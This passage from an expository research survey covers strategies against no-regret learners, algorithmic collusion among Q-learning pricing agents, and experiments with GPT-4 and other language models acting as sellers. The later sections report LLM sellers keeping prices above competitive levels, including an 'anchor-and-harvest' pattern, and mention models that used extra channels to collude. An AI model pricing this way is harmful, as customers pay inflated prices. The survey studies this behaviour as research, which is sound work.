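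This schedule depends on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth, which never helps in an ordinary first-price or second-price auction. But the seller can still earn more than the fixed price would bring if the buyer never overbids. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and pays 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 pays 1/4 but wins only after round 400. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid built up a lead while the lower one was losing. The seller earns 350. In effect, this is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time, and Braverman and colleagues prove that auctions of this form are the best a seller can do against mean-based buyers that never overbid. Even the only bidder for a keyword has to meet a reserve price, and search engines generally don't publish how they set them, so advertisers would find such a schedule hard to spot.

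### Algorithms that resist

In the first example, the buyer kept paying 1 for items worth 1/2 until the last round, although it had learned by round 800 to stop buying items worth 1/4. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that avoids this mistake. The algorithm compares its results with those of every fixed bid and with what it would have earned by bidding as it does when the item is worth less. A buyer using it would stop buying items worth 1/2 soon after round 800, and the seller's revenue would fall to about 300, no more than a fixed price earns.

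They prove that no seller can earn more than the best fixed price from a buyer that uses this algorithm, apart from an error that becomes negligible per round. The buyer cannot gain by acting as if its value were lower, just as a bidder in a truthful auction cannot gain by misstating its value, so the usual limit on revenue from truthful auctions applies.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question to any two-player game with a fixed table of payoffs. One player, the learner, uses a low-regret algorithm, and the other, the optimizer, plans around it. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, *V*, the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best response.

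The optimizer can always earn almost *V* per round by playing its best mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other action then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a low-regret learner can choose other actions in only a negligible share of rounds.

The optimizer can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below. Each cell shows the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's, and *s* is a small positive number.

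| Optimizer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, *s* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner does better with Middle, so *V* is 0. If the optimizer instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, the learner soon settles on Left, which has the best record in the first half. After the switch, Left's tiny lead disappears and Right, with a total of 0, becomes the best. Middle starts the second half 500 behind and catches up only at the end. The optimizer therefore earns 2 per round for most of the second half, or about 1,000 in total.

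The learner's regret is close to zero, but its swap regret is close to 500, because it would have earned 1 more each time it played Right by playing Middle instead. Low swap regret rules out this kind of loss. It means that each action the learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner used that action. Otherwise, switching to a better action in those rounds would have earned the learner more, and its swap regret would be high. By the definition of *V*, the optimizer then averages at most *V* in the rounds for each action, and so at most *V* over the whole game.

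Any low-regret algorithm gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions. The buyer in the first example chose between two bids but had more than two strategies, because the item's value kept changing.

The limit also holds when one side's gain is the other's loss, although the optimizer can still make smaller gains. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that these gains remain possible when the learner's feedback is noisy. Under certain conditions, the optimizer's total gain above *V* grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, 100 times as many rounds bring ten times the total gain, so the average gain per round falls to a tenth.

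### Platforms that discover a fixed value

A loss limit of *V* gives the agent little protection if *V* is nearly everything it has to lose. A platform that knows an ad slot is always worth $3 to an advertiser can charge $2.95 every time. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) shows how a platform can find out that value by watching the agent learn.

Suppose the slot is worth either $1 or $3, and the platform starts with a reserve price of $2. The platform can infer that the value is $3 if the agent learns to bid high, and $1 if it learns to stay out. It then sets the reserve a few cents below that value for the remaining rounds, and the agent learns to win for a tiny profit. Okumura proves that platforms can exploit every low-regret algorithm in this way, including those with low swap regret. These algorithms all have to respond well to a price that stays fixed for a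 long time, and that response reveals the value.

Okumura also proposes a defense in which the agent first explores in a way that does not depend on its value, to get a baseline for the platform's behavior. It then learns normally but keeps testing whether the platform's terms match the baseline. If they change in a way that suggests the platform is adapting, the agent permanently stops buying. To keep the agent's business, the platform has to behave as though it had committed to fixed terms before learning the value. The agent's long-run profit is then at least what it would get from the fixed menu of offers that maximizes the platform's expected revenue.

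This would be hard to use on a real ad platform, where prices also drift because of demand and rival bidders. That drift could trigger the test when the platform has done nothing wrong. Carrying out the threat to leave would also hurt the advertiser if the platform reaches most of its customers.

Another approach redefines regret to account for the opponent's reactions. However, *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) shows that players with unlimited memory cannot minimize its version of this measure.

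### How hard it is to exploit a learner

Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be extremely hard, even for an optimizer that knows the learner's algorithm and payoffs. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every fast method for exploiting a learner that uses multiplicative weights will in some games fall short of the best possible total payoff by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, with all distances 1 or 2, into a game where a nearly optimal series of actions would reveal a nearly optimal route.

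*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to any mean-based algorithm that meets a condition on how quickly it reacts. The result holds even if the optimizer can randomize its actions.

These results give advertisers little protection because they concern worst-case games and the optimal strategy, and a platform can profit from a strategy that is far from optimal. A platform that knows the payoffs can compute *V* quickly. For auctions, Braverman and colleagues have already provided an efficient schedule.

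Not knowing the learner's payoffs is probably a bigger obstacle. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) cites an earlier proof that an optimizer without this knowledge may need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game, to get close to *V*. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so after 10,000 rounds the optimizer needs thousands more to change the average much. The paper gives the optimizer a more modest goal, which is to reach an average that no small change would improve much. The optimizer does this by changing the average a little at a time and watching the response. Under some assumptions about the payoffs, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the precision required.

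*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in many games an accurate simulator of the learner reduces the number of interactions needed from exponential to polynomial. Platforms are well placed to build such a simulator because they hold records of how thousands of similar agents have behaved. But relying on a simulator that may be wrong is risky. The paper also proves that, in general, an optimizer cannot guarantee itself both nearly *V* when a prediction of the learner's payoffs is accurate and low regret when it is not.

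The learner may know just as little about the optimizer. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that knows its own payoffs but has only a list of possible payoffs for its opponent, with a probability for each. The paper gives a fast method for constructing the best low-regret algorithm. In effect, the algorithm offers each type of opponent a long-run pattern of play and switches to a low-swap-regret method if the opponent departs from it. Without the low-regret requirement, the learner may do better, but a key step in finding the best algorithm becomes NP-hard.

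### Owners who mislead their own agents

Learning agents can also cost the platform money. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two owners who each tell a bidding agent what an item is worth to them. The agents then use multiplicative weights to bid against each other in a long series of auctions. Only the agents learn, and the auction rule stays fixed.

In a second-price auction between agents with values of 1 and 0.5, the winner should pay 0.5. In the simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average. The agent with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won nearly every auction. The other agent then earned nothing no matter what it bid, so it had no reason to prefer one bid over another. Its bids, which set the price, stayed scattered between 0 and 0.5.

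This gives owners a reason to misreport their values to their own software. An owner who honestly reports a value of 0.4 will lose to a rival with a value of 0.5. If the owner reports a value of 1 instead, the agent wins at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. Someone bidding directly in a second-price auction could never gain by overstating a value.

Under a first-price rule, owners have no incentive to misreport their values to their agents if the agents are mean-based and their bids converge. The owner with the higher value wins and pays about what the item is worth to the other. But owners do have an incentive to misreport when a first-price auction sells two ad slots at once. With two equally matched owners, one exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat. The platform gets 11% of the total value, down from 31% when both are honest.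 Kolumbus and Nisan expect such losses to be smaller when many advertisers compete.

A platform could also randomize its auction. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a design in which each agent eventually bids the value its owner reported, whatever the rivals report, so the owner does best by reporting honestly.

### High prices without threats

Two sellers can end up charging high prices at their customers' expense even if neither retaliates when the other cuts its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who offer the same product, with the cheaper one making the sale. Customers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses a low-regret algorithm. The other draws its price from the same random distribution in every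 round, whatever the learner does, so it cannot threaten to retaliate.

Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. It therefore settles at a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round on average. The random seller is cheaper in half of the rounds and earns an average of 1/8 per round. Customers pay 0.375 on average, even though neither seller tried to keep prices high.

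The random seller can earn more by favoring high prices. Suppose it charges more than *p* with probability 0.37/*p*, for any *p* from 0.37 to just below 1. It then charges the full price of 1 in 37% of rounds. The learner earns 0.37 per round at any price in that range, because the sales it loses by charging more cancel the gain from the higher price. If the random seller charges 1 slightly more often, the learner's best price is just below 1. The learner then makes the sale whenever the random seller charges 1, and the random seller makes the other sales. Each earns about 0.37 per round, so customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this average numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices.

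If the learner has low swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to another algorithm. The learner is responding as well as possible to a fixed distribution, and the random seller earns *V*, the most anyone can earn against such a learner. High prices can therefore last without threats while both sellers maximize their profits.

Prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based low-regret algorithms, or if both have low swap regret. In the mean-based case, the proven upper bound on the time this takes includes a factor of *k*³ᵏ, where *k* is the number of possible prices. That factor is about 10⁷⁸ for 20 prices, so the bound is too large to show how soon customers would benefit.

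Researchers disagree about whether the random seller is doing anything wrong. Many economists would not call its behavior collusion, because there is no enforcement. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, proposes banning every pricing algorithm that lacks low swap regret. He does not consider this case collusion, because collusion requires two parties and each seller must be able to avoid it by its own choices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) similarly argues for audits based on regret, which would catch the random seller.

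The seller's regret is high. By always charging slightly less than the learner, the seller could have earned nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37, but only if the learner had not cut its own price in response. The proposed ban would therefore forbid the seller's most profitable long-run strategy because it looks like a mistake round by round. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that such behavior is easy to outlaw. He told Quanta that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," and that this has not historically been illegal.

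## Simulations of pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

The guarantees for low-regret algorithms do not cover a Q-learner that sets its price according to what its rival charged in the last round. No general theorem shows whether two such algorithms will settle on stable strategies, or whether each will learn to respond well to the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) therefore let pairs of them compete in a simulated market and examined the resulting strategies. Several teams have since repeated the experiment, and Fish and colleagues (2026) used a very similar market with language models as sellers, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

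### The simulated market

Two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same time in every round. Seller 1's sales are

*q*₁ = exp((*a* − *p*₁)/*μ*) / [exp((*a* − *p*₁)/*μ*) + exp((*a* − *p*₂)/*μ*) + exp(*a*₀/*μ*)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, *a* is the quality of the products and *a*₀ is the appeal of buying neither. Customers switch to the cheaper product more readily when *μ* is lower. In the main experiment *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0 and *μ* = 0.25, and each unit costs 1 to make.

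The table shows what the formula gives when both sellers charge the same price. The middle row uses the average price from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers.

| Price | Each seller's share of customers | Customers who buy neither | Profit per seller | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 47% | 6% | 0.223 | 0 |
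| 1.775 | 42% | 17% | 0.322 | 0.67 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36% | 27% | 0.338 | 1 |

The price index in the middle row is (1.775 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues use the same kind of scale for profit instead of price, which gives a higher figure. At a price of 1.775, the sellers are two thirds of the way to the monopoly price but earn about 86% of the extra profit, because profit changes little near its peak.

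Each seller can choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its algorithm stores only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Its table of long-term values has an entry for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all. After each round, the algorithm updates only the entry it has just used, moving it 15% of the way towards the sum of the round's profit and 95% of the highest value in the table for the new situation.

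In round *t*, each seller picks a random price with probability exp(−0.000004*t*) and otherwise picks the price with the highest stored value. The probability of a random pick starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. A session ends when both sellers' preferred prices in every situation have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

Over 1,000 sessions, pairs of sellers ended up with 85% of the extra profit on average, compared with 64% for three sellers and 56% for four. The two sellers in a pair settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, their prices cycled.

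### What happened after a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues did not treat high prices as proof of collusion. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms that had no memory and ignored the future restricted their output even more than algorithms that could punish a rival. The algorithms without memory had no way to enforce collusion, so their high prices probably came from a failure to learn.

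In the new market, the extra profit depended on the sellers' patience and memory. It fell to 16% when sellers valued each round at 35% of the one before, and it was small when they could not remember past prices. But the best-known evidence came from a deviation test, in which researchers force one agent to change its action and measure how the others respond.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, and the experimenters force one of them down to 1.62 for a single round. Its profit rises from 0.323 to 0.355 under the demand formula. In the next round its rival drops to about 1.54, and the first seller, following its own strategy again, also charges a low price. At 1.56 it would earn about 0.25, so it would already have lost more than it gained. Prices usually recover after five to seven rounds.

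Across all sessions, the price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3–4%. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the price war as a punishment and the recovery as a return to cooperation. After a small cut, both sellers set even lower prices in the next round, which they argued could not be explained by prices drifting back to a resting point.

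A seller can fail this test even when its rival is free to undercut it forever. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an example with two sellers, A and B, who can charge only the low Nash price or the high monopoly price. Both charge the low price if A undercut B in the last round. Otherwise both charge the high price.

If the experimenters force A to cut its price once, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and return to the high price after that. A gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable. But A never reacts when B cuts its price, so B could earn 9% more by undercutting A in every round. These strategies therefore make undercutting unprofitable only for A, even though the forced cut produced a price war and a recovery.

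### The same response to a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their 1,024 pairs with learning switched off, so each seller kept following the table it had at the end of training. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, as before. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which is the ideal price for a cartel. The rival still lowered its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51, and this set off the same price war as a cut.

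Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. They noted that punishing any price change, up or down, could still be an equilibrium strategy, although no known human cartel has worked that way. But when they shifted the range of available prices downwards, the algorithms also cut their prices after a rival raised its price towards the Nash level. Such cuts keep prices below the competitive level, so they are hard to explain as a way of protecting collusion.

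The structure of the tables offers a simpler explanation for why prices return to their old values after a disturbance. Once learning stops, the two sellers' tables determine each pair of prices from the previous pair. Only 225 pairs are possible, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final price pair or cycle, so prices would return to it after a disturbance, whatever the cause.

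Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing: 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from any starting point. They took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. To test this interpretation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled pairs of tables with random numbers. Prices still returned after 70% of forced cuts, compared with 99% for trained pairs, although they took 14 rounds instead of five. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but the return itself is weak evidence of a punishment strategy. The argument about small cuts is also weaker, because neighbouring entries in a table can contain very different prices, and prices need not return directly.

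The tables were large enough to store a real punishment strategy. When the researchers wrote one in by hand, the seller charged the Nash price for exactly as long as its rival undercut it, then returned to the high price. The trained sellers also failed to sustain high prices with an opponent that did punish. When matched with a scripted seller that charged a high price until it was first undercut and the Nash price forever after, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. This was a hard test, because the trained sellers had never faced such an opponent and could no longer learn from the result.

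### Better ways to cheat

Enforcement requires every form of undercutting to be unprofitable, but the standard test checks only a single forced price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that such a cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The average net loss was 0.173, less than 3% of the roughly 6.4 in discounted profit that a seller earns by keeping its price at 1.775. They then calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each partner's fixed table, which raised profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers had already found their best response in only one pair.

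The difference arises because, after the single cut, the seller returns to its old strategy, which joins in the price war. A seller that plans ahead can also choose all its later prices. For example, it can steer its partner into a situation where the partner's table contains a high price, then undercut that price. The algorithms never discovered such plans because they had almost stopped exploring by the time high prices became stable.

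Calvano and colleagues concluded that their trained algorithms left very little to exploit, because the sellers lost only 0.2% of their profit on average by not responding perfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this figure measures the gain from changing one choice at a time, and only in situations that normally occur. If they are right, the two figures are compatible. Training also mattered somewhat. When they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, although five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

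I think this result is the strongest part of the challenge, but it applies to a partner that has stopped learning. A Q-learner that was still learning and kept losing sales would revise its table and might lower its prices for a long time. The calculation leaves out the profit a rival would lose as a result, so the trained tables may not deter a clever rival even if continued learning would.

### Pairing strangers

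Each seller had learned how to get back to a high price with one particular partner, and what it had learned worked poorly with others. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from separate training runs, again with learning off, the average price index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. Sellers from pairs that had reached the same price did no better together, so differences in the prices they had learned don't explain the drop.

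Calvano and colleagues had earlier seen a similar collapse when they rematched their sellers with learning still on, with the share of extra profit falling from 85% to about 20%. That agrees with the later experiment, since two sellers with a price index of 0.134 would earn about 22% of the extra profit. But profits mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Changing a seller's rivals might therefore lower prices only until the algorithms adapted. Adapting over tens of thousands of rounds could take a short or a very long time, depending on how often the algorithms set prices.

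High prices may also be able to survive a change of partner. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn rematched sellers that could choose from 20 prices. With learning turned off, prices fell back to the Nash level on average. But when each seller could remember only its own last price, high prices carried over to new partners. A seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so something other than punishment must have kept those prices high.

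### High prices without punishment

One possible cause is that sellers learn at the same time and misread the results. In the earlier example, two shops earn $36 each when both charge $6 and $32 each when both charge $4. If they happen to change prices together, each earns more at $6 and concludes that $6 is the better price. Neither discovers that it could earn $40 by charging $4 while the other stays at $6. Banchio and Mantegazza describe a mechanism of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Both algorithms learn from the same joint choices, so the errors in their estimates are correlated, which keeps both at high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this may be how their own pairs formed.

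The remedy would be to show each shop what it could have earned at other prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this with algorithms designed to maximize only current profit. When the algorithms updated their profit estimate only for the price they had charged, prices stayed high. When they also updated the estimates for every other price, using the profit each would have brought, prices fell to the competitive level. This suggests that a small change in how a seller's software learns can matter more than whether it can retaliate. A real seller can make such updates only if it knows demand well enough to estimate what it would have sold at other prices.

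In a later paper, summarized by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues accepted that some high prices are spurious, meaning that the sellers fail to learn that a lower price would earn more. This can happen when the algorithms start with overly optimistic values for every price. But they still classified the collusion in their original market as genuine, because forced price cuts set off price wars and the collusion weakened when future profits were given less weight. The price wars no longer distinguish well between genuine collusion and spurious high prices. The effect of the weight on future profits is better evidence, though it is indirect, because that weight, called the discount factor, also changes how fast a Q-learner updates its estimates.

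*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, Q-learners can hold high prices with no punishment at all, and that they can also learn to respond to a price cut by abandoning high prices permanently. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of their two-price market, where they could list all 256 pairs of strategies. About 43% ended in an equilibrium with rewards and punishments, and 53% ended in no equilibrium. The sellers nevertheless both charged the high price about 75% of the time. At least in this small market, a good deal of high pricing happened without enforcement.

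The timing of moves also matters. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein had Q-learning algorithms set prices in turn instead of simultaneously. They could reach collusive equilibria when few prices were available, but as the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended up in cycles in which the two sellers behaved differently. Prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level.

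Giving sellers more prices to choose from also weakened coordination when they moved simultaneously. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. However, a seller with 100 prices has a million table entries to learn, and two million rounds of training allow only about two visits to each. Calvano and colleagues trained their sellers until they settled, and with 100 prices the sellers still earned 70% of the extra profit, compared with the roughly 37% they would earn at an index of 0.24. Real shops can choose from many more than 15 prices, so it matters which result is closer to practice, but the difference in training makes the two hard to compare.

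### Q-learners in auctions

Bidders in an auction collude by keeping their bids low, and the payment rule can make this easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learners bid against each other repeatedly. Their bids stayed well below the value of the item in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. The auction rules were fixed, so only the bidders were learning.

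Suppose an item is worth $1 to each of two bidders, who bid in steps of 5 cents. If one bids 20 cents in a first-price auction, the other does best by bidding 25 cents, because any higher bid would win the same item for more money. Bidders can therefore stay close together at low bids and return to them after a random experiment. In a second-price auction, bids of 25 cents and 90 cents would both win the item for 20 cents. The bidder has no reason to choose the lower bid, and the higher one is more likely to win if the rival bids more next time.

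Other learning algorithms can reverse this ranking, as Kolumbus and Nisan's agents did. Those bidders also valued the item differently, so the learning method may not fully explain the reversal. Still, an ad platform cannot tell which payment rule will bring in more revenue without knowing something about the bidding software.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bids became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Google began to provide this information when it moved its display advertising to first-price auctions. With this figure, a bidder can work out what any other bid it could have made would have earned, much as the sellers could in the experiment by Asker and colleagues.

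### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

The sellers in the original market needed between 400,000 rounds and several million before their behavior stabilized. At one price change a day, 400,000 rounds would take almost 1,100 years, and at one every five minutes, nearly four. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and suggest that companies could train their algorithms offline, in a simulated market, before using them. However, the experiments that paired separately trained algorithms suggest that much of this training would be useless against a rival with a different history. An offline simulation also needs a good estimate of demand, which a company can get only from real customers.

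Profits that arrive so late add almost nothing to the simulated sellers' total discounted profit. Each round's profit is given 95% of the weight of the one before, and den Boer and colleagues calculated that everything after round 165 accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. In those first 165 rounds, the algorithms choose nearly all their prices at random. They earn more than they would at the Nash price only because most of the 15 available prices are above it. If the available prices were spread evenly around the Nash price, random choices would earn over a fifth less than the Nash profit.

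A discount of 5% per round is extreme for software that changes prices daily. A discount factor of 0.9999 per round would be more realistic, since it corresponds to an annual interest rate of about 3.7%. Even then, nearly all the discounted value comes in roughly the first 85,000 rounds, well before the algorithms have settled.

A company that can choose its software may also have little reason to pick Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against a version of EXP3 using that more realistic discount factor. They measured total discounted profit on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When one seller switched to EXP3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both sellers would have to adopt the same algorithm with the same settings at the same moment,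 which suggests an explicit agreement. Two shops that buy the same pricing software might come close to this without an agreement, although they would rarely start at the same time.

It is unclear how much of this research applies to the software that shops use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, but finds no evidence that the method is common in real pricing systems. Faster algorithms might reach high prices sooner, or they might find the profitable deviations that the simulated sellers missed.

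### Demand that does not adapt

The two sellers are the only learners in this market. Customers follow the same demand formula in every round, and no platform decides which product they see. When Calvano and colleagues instead made demand vary at random, the sellers still earned 70–80% of the extra profit. When a third seller entered and left at random, the figure fell below 60%, price wars became milder, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases.

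These changes did not depend on what the sellers charged, but a platform that steers demand may respond to their prices. Suppose both sellers charge 1.775 and one cuts its price to 1.60. Under the original formula, its profit rises by 0.031 in that round. If the platform also gave the cheaper product a better position, equivalent to raising its quality *a* from 2 to 2.1, the gain would be 0.087. A platform that learned from sales might keep changing the size of that boost, which would make the values in the sellers' tables out of date even if their rivals' prices stayed the same.

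## Experiments with language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that Q-learning sellers need. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of language-model sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, and prices ended up above the Nash level within 300 rounds.

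In every round, each seller's price came from a new call to GPT-4. The call included the cost per unit, a price ceiling, the results of the last 100 rounds, and the model's own notes from the previous round. The researchers told the model to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and they did not reveal the demand formula or that the rival was also software. GPT-4 did not change during a session, so the sellers could adapt only through their notes and the record of past rounds. As in the later experiments with language-model sellers, customers followed a fixed formula and there was no learning platform.

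### Small changes to the prompt

Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts that differed only in their last lines. In the first, they asked the sellers to explore different strategies but to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they reminded the sellers that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts, but much higher with the first. Some of the sellers given the first prompt charged more than the monopoly price, and their profits came close to the monopoly level.

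The reminder gave the sellers no new information. Sellers with the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked them whether a lower price usually sells more. The wording therefore seems to have changed what the model focused on.

Plans to avoid price wars probably caused part of the difference. Fish and colleagues went back to an early round of a finished session, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and had it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price averaged 0.039 higher than the original. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting the rival instead lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the other notes in both cases, so the erasure alone cannot explain the opposite effects.

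The increase of 0.039 is only about 9% of the difference between the Nash and monopoly prices. It was larger with the second prompt (0.058) than with the first (0.020), perhaps because sellers with the first prompt were already avoiding price wars. If so, they rarely wrote about it, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in all the sellers' plans mention a price war.

The main results also held with random changes in demand, with products of unequal appeal, and with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. In all these sessions, the sellers could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

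### What sellers see and how often they act

Bichler and colleagues tested language models in their market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. This rule pushes most standard learning algorithms towards the competitive price. The outcome with language models depended heavily on how the researchers connected them to the market.

In one arrangement, similar to that of the GPT-4 experiment, the model received the raw list of past prices, including its rival's, and set one price each round. Two such sellers kept prices high. In another, the model received a summary of past results once every 25 rounds and listed possible prices with a probability for each. Ordinary software then drew the next 25 prices from that list. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. A company might well choose the second arrangement because it needs far fewer calls to the model, which matters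 for cheap goods.

A seller that is shown its rival's high price can match it. If a seller is given only a summary of its own profits, it finds that its high prices earned nothing and shifts its probabilities towards lower ones. Bichler and colleagues imitated this behaviour with a simple search rule that keeps most of the old probabilities, adds weight to prices that recently made money and tries only a few higher ones. But the two setups differ in the price history the seller sees, the form of its answer and the time between decisions, so comparing them does not show which of these matters most.

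The researchers observed a pattern they call "anchor-and-harvest" when they paired a seller that saw raw prices with one that could not see its rival's price. Suppose 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller in every round, production is free and the price ceiling is $10. The first seller charges $10, and the second learns that it can earn $900 by charging $9. The first then drops to $8 for one round, earns $800, and returns to $10 before its rival has adjusted. If it does this every fifth round, it averages $160 per round and its rival averages $720. Customers pay $8.80 on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

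The numbers are invented, but this example shows how both sellers can profit from prices that never settle. The low price brings in sales and need not be a punishment. A regulator could miss the pattern by looking only for stable high prices, or might mistake the brief price cuts for competition.

Language models also earned more than standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits. Those algorithms explore for a long time, and markets made up only of them took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. A language model can undercut them while they are still trying high prices. This advantage mostly disappeared against algorithms that use the rival's price to work out what each price they could have charged would have earned.

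### Sellers with different goals and information

Two companies rarely give their software the same instructions and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied one difference at a time between sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They expected unequal patience to weaken collusion, and the earlier example of two shops shows why. A shop that cuts its price from $6 to $4 earns $40 instead of $36 for one round, but only $32 per round once its rival has permanently matched the cut. Staying at $6 pays only if the shop values each round at least half as much as the one before. A shop that values the next round at 90% of the current one would stay at $6, but one that values it at 30% would cut its price, so the patient shop cannot keep prices high on its own.

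The researchers controlled how patient the sellers were by telling them in the prompt how far ahead to look when maximizing profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data about past prices than the other | 7% |
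| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model (32 and 14 billion parameters), both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The rise to 36% with three sellers may not mean that they coordinated better than two did. Adding sellers can lower the Nash price and raise the monopoly price, which leaves more room to raise prices. In the market Calvano and colleagues studied, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. The fall to 11% and then 3% is therefore stronger evidence that having more sellers makes high prices harder to sustain.

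The low prices against Q-learners are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues ran these sessions for up to 1,000 rounds, which is very short for a Q-learner. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that prices stayed high when the two sellers used different pricing agents. The outcome probably depends on which agents are paired, because a slow learner and a second language model react very differently to a high price.

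### Four companies' models in one market

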